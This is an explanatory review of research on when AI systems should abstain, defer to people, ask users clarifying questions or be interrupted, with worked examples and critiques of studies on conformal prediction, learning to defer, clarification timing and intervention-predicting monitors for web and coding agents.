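The effects are small. Removing a quarter of the predictions for new users reduces the error by about 4%. Removing predictions at random gives errors between 1.024 and 1.028, so the dip to 1.021 may be mostly noise, though the rise to 1.035 probably isn't.

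Doku also tried to fix the thresholds by re-estimating them on recent ratings. This raised the average error slightly, because the counts ranked the cases wrongly and a new threshold doesn't change the ranking. Signals based on time, such as how long ago the user last rated a film, worked better. They reduced the error to 1.017, and it stayed at about that level. Adding the counts back made the results worse again.

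This suggests that a hotel assistant should look at how old a user's bookings are as well as how many there are. Asking the user might resolve this kind of uncertainty faster than any signal would.

### Detectors of exceptional cases

A developer can train a detector to recognise cases where the system will make large errors, instead of estimating confidence, and call a person for those cases. Doku labelled the worst 5% of the training predictions as exceptions and trained a classifier to spot them. Its AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was 0.711 on the training ratings and 0.624 on later ones. The share of predictions with errors that large rose from 5% to 14%. He concludes that exceptions are not a stable category, because a case that was exceptional last year may be ordinary now.

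The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The film model was fitted to the training ratings, so its errors on them would be smaller than on new ratings even if nobody's taste had changed. All three of his tests involve some shift in users, films or time, so without a test on randomly held-out ratings we cannot tell how much of the decline comes from the shift.

But he also found that a similar classifier, trained to predict large errors and used to rank the later ratings, reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.016 when it removed a quarter of them. Only disagreement among models did better. So a detector of exceptions may still be a better trigger than observation counts, even after losing much of its accuracy.

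### High accuracy on few cases

A confidence signal can meet the condition perfectly and still leave people with nearly all the work. Doku applied a confidence threshold to a model that sorted 10,000 hospital stays into 12 types of care. The signal combined the margin between the two most likely types with how much relevant evidence the record contained. It was well calibrated, and accuracy rose at every step.

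| Threshold | Cases kept | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |

The model was usually wrong, and its confidence signal correctly reflected this. To reach 93% accuracy, the system would keep about 300 cases and pass 9,700 to hospital staff.

All of these experiments come from one author's preprint. The evidence on changed circumstances comes mainly from one small, old dataset, and the models are simple compared with current recommenders. He used only stored data, so no experiment shows what happened to a case after the system declined to act on it. The fallback in his framework doesn't have to be a person, so the results can't show that calling one would have helped.

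### Short lists with a guarantee

A system can also use its uncertainty to decide how many options to offer a person. Conformal prediction builds these lists of options, called prediction sets, so that they include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

The method needs past cases with known answers. Suppose a developer has 99 such cases for a system that identifies objects in photographs. For each one, the developer looks up the probability the system gave to the right answer, then sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest. The 90th is the cutoff. If it is 15%, the system lists every answer with a probability of at least 15% for each new photograph. A blurred picture might get "dog" at 48%, "cat" at 31% and "bear" at 17%, so the system lists all three. For a clear picture with "dog" at 97%, it lists only "dog".

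If new cases resemble the past ones, about 90% of the lists will contain the right answer. This is an average, so the figure could be 98% for clear pictures and 60% for blurred ones. The guarantee also weakens when circumstances change and new cases no longer resemble the past ones.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, studied how often a list of possible answers should be allowed to leave out the right one. A longer list leaves it out less often but makes the choice harder. The researchers compared a strict version, in which people had to choose from the list, with a lenient one, in which they could also give another answer. In an experiment in which 2,751 people identified objects in photographs, people were more accurate with the strict version, even though it guaranteed a wrong answer whenever the right one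 was missing from the list. With the lenient version, people had to judge when to give an answer that wasn't on the list, and apparently they often judged badly.

This comparison doesn't show that a list is better than no list. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) makes this criticism of the early experiments and reports its own evidence that people can use prediction sets effectively. A strict list can also harm someone who would have been right without it. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez developed a way to cap how often this happens. Using answers from two studies with people, they found a trade-off between limiting that harm and raising average accuracy.

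In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought simulated wildfires by choosing which burning tile to put out next. An AI agent scored the tiles, and players could choose only from those that scored close to the best one. The lists of allowed tiles have no conformal guarantee because they are based on gaps between scores.

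Players with the lists did about 30% better than players without them and just over 2% better than the AI agent alone. This is complementarity by a narrow margin, achieved by people who were much worse than the agent unaided. Players didn't have to decide when to trust the agent, because the lists had already removed the choices it rated worst.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against drawing general conclusions about the best frequency or method from one experiment. It also notes that a coverage guarantee does not guarantee good decisions. A list of three hotels that includes the best one satisfies the guarantee even if another of the three would ruin the trip.

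### Accuracy on the cases that remain

Suppose a developer reports that a confidence threshold raised a system's accuracy from 84% to 93%. The figure covers only the cases the system kept. Accuracy for the whole arrangement is

coverage × selective accuracy + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of whoever handles the rest

*The Alignment Tax* reports that a system's accuracy on a set of school-level mathematics problems rose from 84.4% to 93.2% when it kept only the half it was most certain of, so it must have been right on 75.6% of the other half. If people took over that other half and solved 70% of it, overall accuracy would fall from 84.4% to 81.6%, although accuracy on the kept half would still be 93.2%.

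Staff have a much lower accuracy to beat in the hospital example, since the model was right on only about 33% of the cases it would pass on. If staff were right on 60% of those cases, overall accuracy would rise from 34.8% to 61%. But if they were equally accurate on the other 300, they would reach 60% by handling every case themselves, so the threshold would add one percentage point and save them 3% of the work.

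To divide cases well between a person and an AI, a system must identify where the person is better. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, show that a system cannot fully do this when the person relies on information it cannot observe. The assistant could not observe that the traveller had a cousin in Lisbon, so its confidence could not show that her check was worth more there than in Porto.

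## Deferral: predicting whether a person would choose better

A system that abstains only needs to estimate how reliable its own selection is, but one that defers must also estimate how well a particular person would do on the same case. A confidence threshold would pass the 50 hard applications to whoever worked at the firm, Ana or Ben. A deferral rule would pass them on only if that person was Ana, who does better on them than the system.

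### The rule when human time is free

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) named this problem "learning to defer". They showed that a system could be more accurate and fairer if it considered the expert's strengths and biases when deciding which cases to hand over.

A learning-to-defer system has a classifier, which chooses an answer, and a router, which decides whether to use that answer or hand the case to a person. Let r be 1 if the router hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't. The system's loss on the case is

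(1 − r) × [classifier is wrong] + r × [person is wrong]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The average loss over many cases is therefore the error rate of the whole arrangement. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the rule that minimises it. The router should defer case x when

h(x) ≥ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the most likely answer, given all the data about the case, and h(x) is the probability that the person is right. This is the cost rule with c set to zero.

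The best router may defer even when no classifier could do better with the data, because the person may have private information.

### Training the classifier and the router together

The developer needs a record of past cases that includes the input, the correct answer and the person's answer. For a system that reads chest X-rays, these would be the image, the confirmed diagnosis and the radiologist's reading.

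Developers want to minimise the system's error rate, but they train it by minimising a surrogate loss instead. Training makes small changes to a model in whichever direction lowers the loss. A small change usually leaves every decision as it was, so the error rate stays the same and cannot be used to choose a direction. A surrogate loss changes smoothly as the model changes, and minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the error rate.

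Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent estimators for learning to defer to an expert*, found a surrogate with this property. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer. If an X-ray is either healthy or shows pneumonia, the model produces three scores, for "healthy", "pneumonia" and "defer", and converts them into shares that add up to 1. The loss on one past case is

−log(share of the correct answer) − [person was right] × log(share of "defer")

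The first term falls as the correct answer gets a larger share. The second term, which counts only in cases the person got right, falls as "defer" gets a larger share. Because the shares add up to 1, a larger share for one option leaves less for the others. After training, the system picks the option with the largest share.

To see why this gives the right rule, suppose the model cannot tell apart a group of X-rays, of which 70% are healthy and 30% show pneumonia, and the radiologist reads 80% of them correctly. The average loss is lowest when the shares for "healthy", "pneumonia" and "defer" are in the proportions 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8, or about 39%, 17% and 44%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system sends these X-rays to the radiologist. If she read only 60% of them correctly, "healthy" would have 44% and "defer" 38%, so the system would answer "healthy". "Defer" has the largest share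 exactly when h is higher than p.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the classifier and the deferral rule could be trained separately, because the best classifier is the same whether or not a person is available. Real models are limited, and joint training can let the classifier concentrate on the cases it won't defer to a person. Some developers instead train a separate model to predict the person's errors and compare its output with the classifier's confidence.

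Records of people's unaided decisions are often harder to obtain than the model. A hospital may have thousands of X-rays that its radiologists read before it bought an AI system, with later test results to check them against. An employer can't tell how often a recruiter was right to decline an applicant. A hotel assistant would need its user to choose dozens of hotels without help before it could predict when she would choose better than it does.

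### Deferring part of a case

If the AI is reliable on most of a case, handing the whole case to a person wastes some of their time. Tan and colleagues' peer-review method defers only part of a case, by requesting human judgments on only some aspects of a paper.

Their test used ICLR papers from 2019 and 2021, and the aim was to predict the average overall score that each paper's reviewers gave it. Three inexpensive language models scored the papers on all ten aspects, which include originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. A language model also read the published reviews and estimated the score that each reviewer would probably have given on each aspect, as no reviewers took part in the experiment.

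The selection rule is estimated from past papers that have both kinds of score. For each aspect, the researchers predict the human score from the AI scores and keep the remainder, which is the part of the human judgment that the AI missed. They then measure how strongly the remainder predicts the overall score. The value of asking a person about an aspect is

(effect of the remainder on the overall score)² × variance of the remainder

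A constant bias in the AI's scores adds nothing to this value. If a model scores clarity 0.2 too high on every paper, the developer can subtract 0.2 without asking anyone. But if it gives nearly every paper the same originality score while reviewers' scores vary widely, large disagreements remain after correcting for any constant bias, and a human judgment is worth having if originality affects the overall score. Asking people about the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement between AI and human did clearly worse.

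The results for one of the models, GPT-5-mini, were as follows. Overall scores run from 1 to 10.

| Information used to predict the overall score | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| The overall score the model gave when asked directly | 1.87 |
| The model's ten aspect scores | about 0.70 |
| Ten human aspect scores | 0.481 |
| The model's ten aspect scores and three human ones | 0.475 |

With the other two models, three human scores brought the error to within 0.004 and 0.013 points of full human review, and two came close.

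This comparison is somewhat generous, because the human aspect scores come from the same reviews as the overall scores. Tan and colleagues ran a stricter test that took the human aspect scores from one reviewer and predicted the average score of the others. In that test, three aspects closed 89–95% of the gap between using the AI's scores alone and using every score from both sources, compared with 94–98% in the original test.

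However, the rule did not adapt to individual papers. When it could request three human judgments, it always chose evidence, originality and significance, so a fixed list would have given the same result. Rules that could choose different aspects for different papers did slightly worse. The experiment therefore shows which questions a person should answer about papers in general. Because it counts the human scores as correct, it cannot show which papers a person would judge better than the AI.

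The rule also never chose ethics and societal impact. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, so human scores on it hardly varied and the rule gave it almost no value. A rare ethical problem can still be a good reason to reject a paper, so Tan and colleagues recommend that a conference decide in advance which aspects people must always assess. They make no claim about how much time the rule saves. A reviewer still has to read the paper, so answering three questions instead of ten may save much less than 70% of the work.

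### CoDoC

CoDoC, an early medical example, uses much less information about each case (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*). It is a router that works alongside an existing diagnostic AI. It learns from three facts about each past case: the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' conclusion, and whether the patient had the disease. It does not use the medical image. From these facts, CoDoC identifies the scores at which clinicians were more reliable than the AI, and it sends new cases with those scores to clinicians. A hospital can therefore add it to a commercial product without retraining the product.

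In UK breast screening, two people usually read each mammogram and an arbitrator settles disagreements. On past cases, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than this procedure with the same rate of missed cancers, and it reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

Because CoDoC uses only the score, it treats two patients with the same score alike, even if one has a kind of tumour that clinicians find easily. The evaluation also reused decisions that clinicians had made without CoDoC deferring cases to them. The results therefore assume that clinicians would be just as accurate on the same cases after a deferral, which later research has questioned.

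### What the person is told

Bondi, Koster and colleagues, in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether the message that comes with a deferred case affects accuracy. The task was to say whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal, which can be hard when the animal is distant or camouflaged. Movement, wind and heat all trigger these cameras, and about seven in ten pictures contain no animal.

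The router deferred an image when the AI's score fell between two thresholds. The researchers used volunteers' past labels to set the thresholds to maximize the system's accuracy while deferring about 1% of images. On those past labels, the AI was right 97.2% of the time and individual volunteers 96.1%. A perfect router would have reached 99.4%.

The researchers then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred images. Twenty came with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. Participants were right on 58.4% of images with no message and 61.9% with the note alone. Showing the prediction reduced accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over images with and without the note.

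Wrong predictions lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it. Compared with no message, seeing the AI's prediction without the note lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on images the AI had misclassified and raised it by 5.1 points on images it had classified correctly. Participants already agreed with most of the AI's correct answers, so there was less room for improvement on those images. They followed the prediction more often when they were less confident in their own judgment.

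These averages depend on the choice of images, which the researchers selected so that the AI was right exactly half the time. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would help on average only if the AI was right on more than about 63% of the deferred images. Whether to hide the prediction therefore depends on how accurate the AI is on the cases it defers.

The benefit of the note is harder to explain. Bondi and colleagues believe it led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate more, but they didn't measure effort. They also don't expect the same pattern in every task or at every level of expertise. At a deferral rate of 1%, a gain of 3.5 points on the deferred images adds less than 0.04 points to the whole system's accuracy, but it would add more if the system deferred a third of its cases.

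A system could also decide case by case whether to show its prediction. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* that a system that can show only some of its predictions should show those that most reduce the person's expected error, and never one that would increase it. They estimate the reduction from decisions on the same case by people who saw the prediction and people who didn't. In two user studies, their policy did at least as well as letting people choose when to see the extra information, although its advantage varied between tasks.

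### An uneven mix of cases

Deferral also changes the mix of cases a person sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. In the training images, 3.2% showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax.

This may be the right choice, since a classifier that has seen few examples of a condition is likely to be bad at recognising it. But it can leave the person with a very uneven set of cases. When the researchers made one type of galaxy rare in the training data of an astronomical image classifier, that type's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% with two of the three methods, and to 67% with the third.

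In an experiment on how the balance of types affects people's accuracy, 226 participants each classified 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each type, one saw 90% smooth galaxies and one saw 10%. Participants did worse on whichever type was more common in their set. They classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when the types were balanced, but only 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth. Because the common type made up most of the set, overall accuracy was about 65% in both uneven groups, compared with 75% in the balanced one.

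Research on airport screening and mammography would suggest the opposite, since people searching for rare targets tend to miss them. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants behaved more like students who start to doubt their answers in a multiple-choice exam after choosing the same letter many times in a row. In the uneven groups, participants who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were less likely to be right than those who changed after a short run. The balanced group showed no such decline. This analysis was exploratory. Participants also never learned whether their answers were correct, so radiologists who get test results back might behave differently and adjust to an uneven mix.

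If the effect carries over, a router trained on a radiologist's ordinary work would overestimate h for the cases it sends her. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be mostly of one kind, but they didn't test whether this helps.

### Fatigue and changing skill

The rule h(x) ≥ p(x) also assumes that a person is as accurate at the end of a shift as at the start. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at different times of day. They correctly cleared 82.7% of the healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

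Mou and colleagues built routers that take time into account. One learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a sequence of cases. Another also uses the person's recent record of right and wrong answers. They tested both on sequences of 50 small photographs, using simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators.

The router that used the recent record raised the whole system's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points for the three annotators, compared with a router that ignored time. The largest gain was for an annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply after the 30th image. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance.

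Most of the gain came from learning each annotator's usual pattern over a session. Withholding all information about recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Recent answers were more useful when the simulated expert had an unexpected bad spell. If its radiologists tire predictably, a hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a simple rule that defers fewer cases to them late in the morning.

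In a test on chest X-rays, the average AUROC of the system's answers rose from 0.792 to about 0.837. Mou and colleagues based the simulated radiologist's decline over the day on a real study of fatigue, but exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. Hospitals can therefore infer little from the size of this gain about what to expect.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models fatigue as a result of deferral. Only the cases deferred to the expert add to their workload. The simulated expert's accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls. In one example, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and then falls towards 70%.

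This means a deferral can do harm even when the person has time to spare. Suppose reading one more X-ray makes a radiologist half a percentage point less accurate on each of the next 20 she reads. That adds 0.1 expected errors later, so the router should defer the X-ray only if h exceeds p by more than 0.1. A router that compares h and p one case at a time ignores these later errors and will defer too many cases. Zhang and colleagues trained their router to plan over a whole session, with limits on how many cases it could defer. They report that it was more accurate than earlier methods that deferred the same share of cases.

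Their simulated experts, like those in Mou and colleagues' photograph test, make errors at random, so they are as likely to be wrong on an easy image as on a hard one. These experiments show that a router can learn when a person is tired, but they show little about whether it can learn which cases suit that person. The replay of real answers is better evidence because real annotators find some images harder than others.

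Tracking a person's accuracy also creates new problems. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use the records to monitor staff. They add that people should stay able to override the router, because it takes over more cases when it rates a person as unreliable, and it may be making errors itself. Its rating can also become outdated. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no new answers from her to show that she is more accurate again after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest still sending her an occasional case to check.

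## Unclear preferences and the timing of questions to the user

A hotel-booking assistant can have complete, reliable information about two hotels and still be unable to determine which one to book. Suppose a user needs one night in Coimbra. One hotel is quiet but a 25-minute walk from the station, and the other is next to the station on a noisy street. The listings include prices, distances and noise levels, but not whether the user would rather walk or put up with the noise.

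Uncertainty about a user's preferences differs from uncertainty about facts. A radiologist may misread an X-ray that a system defers to her, but a user can usually say whether noise bothers her. In the cost rule, h is therefore close to 1 for a clear question about the user's own tastes. It is harder to decide which questions are worth the user's time.

### The value of a question

Suppose the user's past bookings suggest a 70% chance that she would prefer the quiet hotel. If the assistant books it without asking, there is a 30% chance of a wrong pick, which would leave her €40 worse off. Assume that she answers questions truthfully and values the time and attention each one takes at €3. Asking avoids an expected loss of €12 (0.3 × €40), so it has a net benefit of €9.

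| Situation | Chance of a wrong pick | Loss from a wrong pick | Asking saves | After the cost of €3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her past bookings are mixed | 30% | €40 | €12 | €9 |
| She has nearly always chosen quiet hotels | 5% | €40 | €2 | −€1 |
| The two hotels are almost equally good for her | 50% | €5 | €2.50 | −€0.50 |

Only the first question is worth asking. An assistant that used a confidence threshold would ask the third question first, because it is least sure of the answer, even though little is at stake.

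If the answer leaves some doubt, h is below 1 and the question saves less.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general definition, which also covers choices among many candidates:

value of a question = expected utility after the answer − expected utility of acting now − cost of asking

To calculate the first term, the assistant works out which hotel it would book after each possible answer and how good that hotel would probably be. It then averages these estimates, weighting each by the probability of that answer.

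A question is useful only if its answer could change the booking. Asking about sea views might reveal a lot about the user's taste, but it wouldn't help with a booking in Coimbra, which is inland. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make this objection to systems that choose the question expected to reduce their uncertainty the most.

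Some questions also burden the user more than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts each question an agent asks and adds penalties for those that are hard to read or unlikely to produce a useful answer. "Quiet or close to the station?" might cost the user €3, while a paragraph that compares six hotels could cost her €10.

### Tests on shopping and household tasks

Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities in their formula and tested the rule on several tasks. In one, an agent saw which flights a user had picked in five earlier rounds and had to predict the next choice. In another, the researchers removed details from shopping requests, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" became "buy a t-shirt". The agent could ask about the missing details before buying, and a language model scored how closely the purchase matched the original request.

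The rule did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, although the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task and cost. On the shopping task, however, a well-chosen confidence threshold did about as well with one of the two models, and the rule's main advantage there was that it didn't require finding a threshold.

The rule's two failures came in a guessing game, when the penalty for asking questions was highest. At a penalty of 0.05 per question, the rule earned 5.01 points and the best alternative earned 3.65. At 0.10, the rule earned 1.38 and the best alternative 2.28. At 0.20, the rule lost 0.96 points, while an agent that never asked would have scored zero. With accurate estimates, the rule should do at least as well on average as never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

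Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a similar rule on household tasks in which an agent had to learn a user's preferences. The agent satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an agent that always asked. Language models played the users, so the results don't show how real people would react to the questions.

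They also considered users who correct the agent after it acts. Like free cancellation, easy correction makes a question less useful, if the user notices the mistake. In a question-answering test where corrections were easy, their agent often concluded that it should answer first and let the user correct it.

### Early and late questions

The timing of a question also matters, because an agent can do a lot of work on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of steps. The missing piece was the goal in some tasks, such as what kind of report to produce, and an input in others, such as which data to use. The table covers a set of tasks that require software tools and gives the share that agents solved at least once in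 three attempts.

| Missing piece | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

Learning the goal early restored nearly all the lost performance, but 70% of the way through was too late to help. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays valuable until about halfway. That seems too late, since the gain falls from 13 points at the 10% mark to three at the 30% mark. The groups are also small, with 5 to 28 task-model pairs for each type of information.

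Their simple explanation is that a question can save at most 1 − C times what it would have saved at the start, where C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. For example, a question that was worth €12 before the agent began planning a trip can save at most €2.40 once 80% of its actions depend on the answer, so it is no longer worth paying €3 to ask.

Asking late can still help. In coding tasks where the agent was missing a rule it had to follow, supplying the rule at the 90% mark raised the success rate from 56% to 68%. This contradicts the paper's broader claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

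In a separate test, three models from late 2025 could choose when to ask the user a question. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The first experiment suggests that those questions came too late to fix a wrong goal.

### When people step in unprompted

Another approach is to track when people interrupt an agent and train it to predict those moments. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) is a browser extension that makes this possible. Its agent highlights the next action it proposes, such as clicking a button, and carries it out after five seconds unless the user objects. The user can also pause the agent, take some steps herself and then let it resume. The five-second window corresponds roughly to level 6 on Sheridan's scale, where the system acts unless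 a person vetoes the action in time.

On 27 web tasks, a GPT-4o agent succeeded 48% of the time alone and 95% of the time with a person, who took about one in seven of the steps. People working alone succeeded 89% of the time. With a much weaker model, the person and agent together succeeded only 81% of the time, so people would have done better without the agent. Three of the researchers acted as the users, and the difference between 89% and 95% is fewer than two tasks.

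Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues then used CowPilot to collect a dataset called CowCorpus (*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, 2026). Each of 20 participants completed ten standard web tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten of their own choice, for 400 sessions in total. Participants could attempt a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so the data may leave out some of the worst failures.

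Participants took an average of 1.6 steps per session on the standard tasks and 0.9 on their own tasks. These averages imply about 500 human steps in total, but the paper reports 1,476 and does not explain the difference.

Participants stepped in for three main reasons:

- **Errors.** The agent clicked the wrong thing, acted too soon or repeated an action that wasn't working.
- **Preferences.** It ignored a stated requirement, such as shoes under $100, or chose something the user hadn't specified, such as a brand of toothpaste.
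- **Difficult websites.** It struggled with menus, captchas or pages that failed to load. Some users also took over early to prevent a mistake they had seen before.

Only the toothpaste example involves unclear preferences. Ignoring a price limit is an error, since the user had already said what she wanted. Some participants didn't think to mention a preference until they saw the agent go against it. This suggests that asking everything at the start wouldn't work either, because a user may not know she cares about the brand until she sees the wrong one in the basket.

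Guo and colleagues grouped the participants by how often they intervened, how many steps they took, how late they stepped in and whether they returned control to the agent. This produced four styles:

| Style | How often users intervene | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | Let the agent finish most tasks |
| Takeover | Infrequently and late | Usually finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, fairly late | Alternate with the agent |
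| Collaborative | Selectively and earlier | Make a short correction and hand back control |

The researchers set the clustering method to find four groups, so the 20 participants averaged five per group. The styles describe these participants usefully, but other users might not fit them.

### Predicting an intervention

Before each action by the agent, a model predicted whether the user would step in. Its input was the earlier steps, the current web page and the proposed action, and its output was either "ask the user" or "continue". The researchers left out the hands-off group because it had no interventions to predict. Users intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set.

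Interventions are rare, so a model that never predicts one is right 85.3% of the time but useless for detecting them. F1 is a better measure than accuracy. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted interventions that happened) and recall (the share of actual interventions that the model predicted). The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Interventions found, of 37 | False alarms | Step accuracy | Intervention F1 | Timing score |
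|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts one | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Always predicts one | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no examples | 12 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.231 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 64.1% | 0.318 | 0.243 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.302 | 0.303 |

The best of the trained models, Gemma, found 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms, so its step accuracy equals that of a model that never predicts an intervention. Gemini had a slightly higher F1 without any training on this data, but it raised far more false alarms.

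The paper's headline result is an improvement of 61.4–63.4 percentage points in step accuracy over two untrained models, which were right on only 24% and 18% of steps. Untrained Gemma predicted an intervention at most steps, so most of its improvement came from learning to let the agent continue.

The timing score measures whether a model predicts an intervention at the right step. For each actual intervention, the formula is

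score = σ(m − 0.2 × sum of d²) / σ(1)

Here m is 1 if the model predicted the intervention at exactly the right step and 0 if it didn't, and d is how many steps too early each false alarm came. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and dividing by σ(1) gives a perfect prediction a score of 1. A single false alarm lowers the score to 0.75 if it comes two steps early and to 0.02 if it comes five steps early.

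By this formula, a model that never predicts an intervention would score 0.68, but the paper reports 0, so the researchers must have scored missed interventions differently. The score also counts early questions as mistakes. An agent that asked about toothpaste brands at the start would score badly if the user stepped in only when she saw the wrong brand, even though the early question would have made her intervention unnecessary.

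### The PlowPilot ratings

Guo and colleagues put their trained models into PlowPilot, a new version of the extension that asks the user to step in only when a model predicts that she would. PlowPilot used the same agent as CowPilot, and its average ratings on six questions, on topics such as control, effort and speed, were 36.8% higher.

This is weak evidence that the predictions helped. The researchers invited all 20 original participants back, but only four came, and perhaps those who had liked the first version were more likely to return. The other 12 people who rated PlowPilot had never used CowPilot, so most of the comparison is between different people. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to a version.

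The researchers found no significant difference between the ratings of new and returning participants. With four people in one group, the test could easily have missed a difference. For two of the six questions, they report only that the p-value was above 0.01, so those differences could still be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

The results are also ratings, not task outcomes. Participants felt more strongly that the agent saved them time, but they may not have finished sooner or made fewer mistakes. Even if the improvement is real, they may have liked being interrupted less. A version that asked equally rarely, but at random moments, would have shown whether the predictions mattered.

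### Will intervene, should intervene

Even a perfect prediction of when users step in would not show when they should. A user might replace the quiet Coimbra hotel with one that has a slightly higher guest rating, even though she would enjoy both equally. A model trained on her behaviour would learn to ask her about such choices, and each question would cost €3 and save nothing. She might also misread a listing and replace a good hotel with a bad one.

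The opposite case, where a user should step in but doesn't, is more dangerous. Suppose a hands-off user isn't watching when the assistant books a non-refundable room for the wrong weekend. The training data would record that the assistant was right to continue. If all her sessions looked like this, a model of her behaviour would learn never to ask her anything, however expensive the mistakes.

A model of behaviour estimates the chance that the user will intervene, but the cost rule depends on the difference between the outcomes with and without the intervention. The two are related, since people often step in because something has gone wrong. The relation is weakest for users who pay little attention, who are also the users who most need a good trigger.

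### A monitor trained on hindsight

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, trained HiSentinel, a monitor for coding agents, on a label closer to the one the cost rule requires. HiSentinel reads each action before the agent carries it out, then allows it, sends the agent a correction, or pauses the agent to ask a person for missing information or permission.

To create the labels, a language model examined recorded coding sessions, including what happened after each action. Its instructions were to recommend an intervention only if the problem threatened the task, the agent wasn't already fixing it, and the intervention would prevent a specific loss or remove a specific obstacle. Human reviewers then rejected 570 of the 2,252 proposed interventions.

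The researchers also trained a large "teacher" model that could see what happened next, and used it to train small monitors that work without that information.

With the larger of two monitors, one coding agent solved 22 of 50 tasks instead of 15. On 100 tasks with important details removed, it solved 33 instead of 23. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger agent, improved from 60% to 66% on the first set and from 58% to 61% on the second, but processed much more text.

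In the 50-task test, the monitor intervened 242 times. The researchers judged 109 of these interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. With the monitor, the agent solved eight tasks that it had failed on its own, and failed one that it had solved.

The labels are still judgments, not measured differences in outcome, because each recording shows what happened after the agent's action but not what would have happened after an intervention. Measuring the difference would require running the same cases with and without an intervention, or assigning interventions at random. The tests also used a simulated user, with access to the full task description, to answer questions.

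Zhao and colleagues found that versions of the monitor with fewer false alarms led to fewer solved tasks, because they also missed more problems. A coding agent can often ignore an unnecessary correction, but an unnecessary question is more of a burden on a person. The best balance between false alarms and missed problems when correcting an agent may therefore be a poor one when asking people questions.

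### Skips, searches and "not interested" buttons

Video platforms rarely ask users what they want to see. They base recommendations on what users do, and most of those signals are ambiguous. A skip may mean that the user dislikes the topic, has already seen the video or is short of time. A repeated search may mean that the first results were bad or that the user wants more of the same. Pressing a "not interested" button is a clearer signal, but the user has to find the button first.

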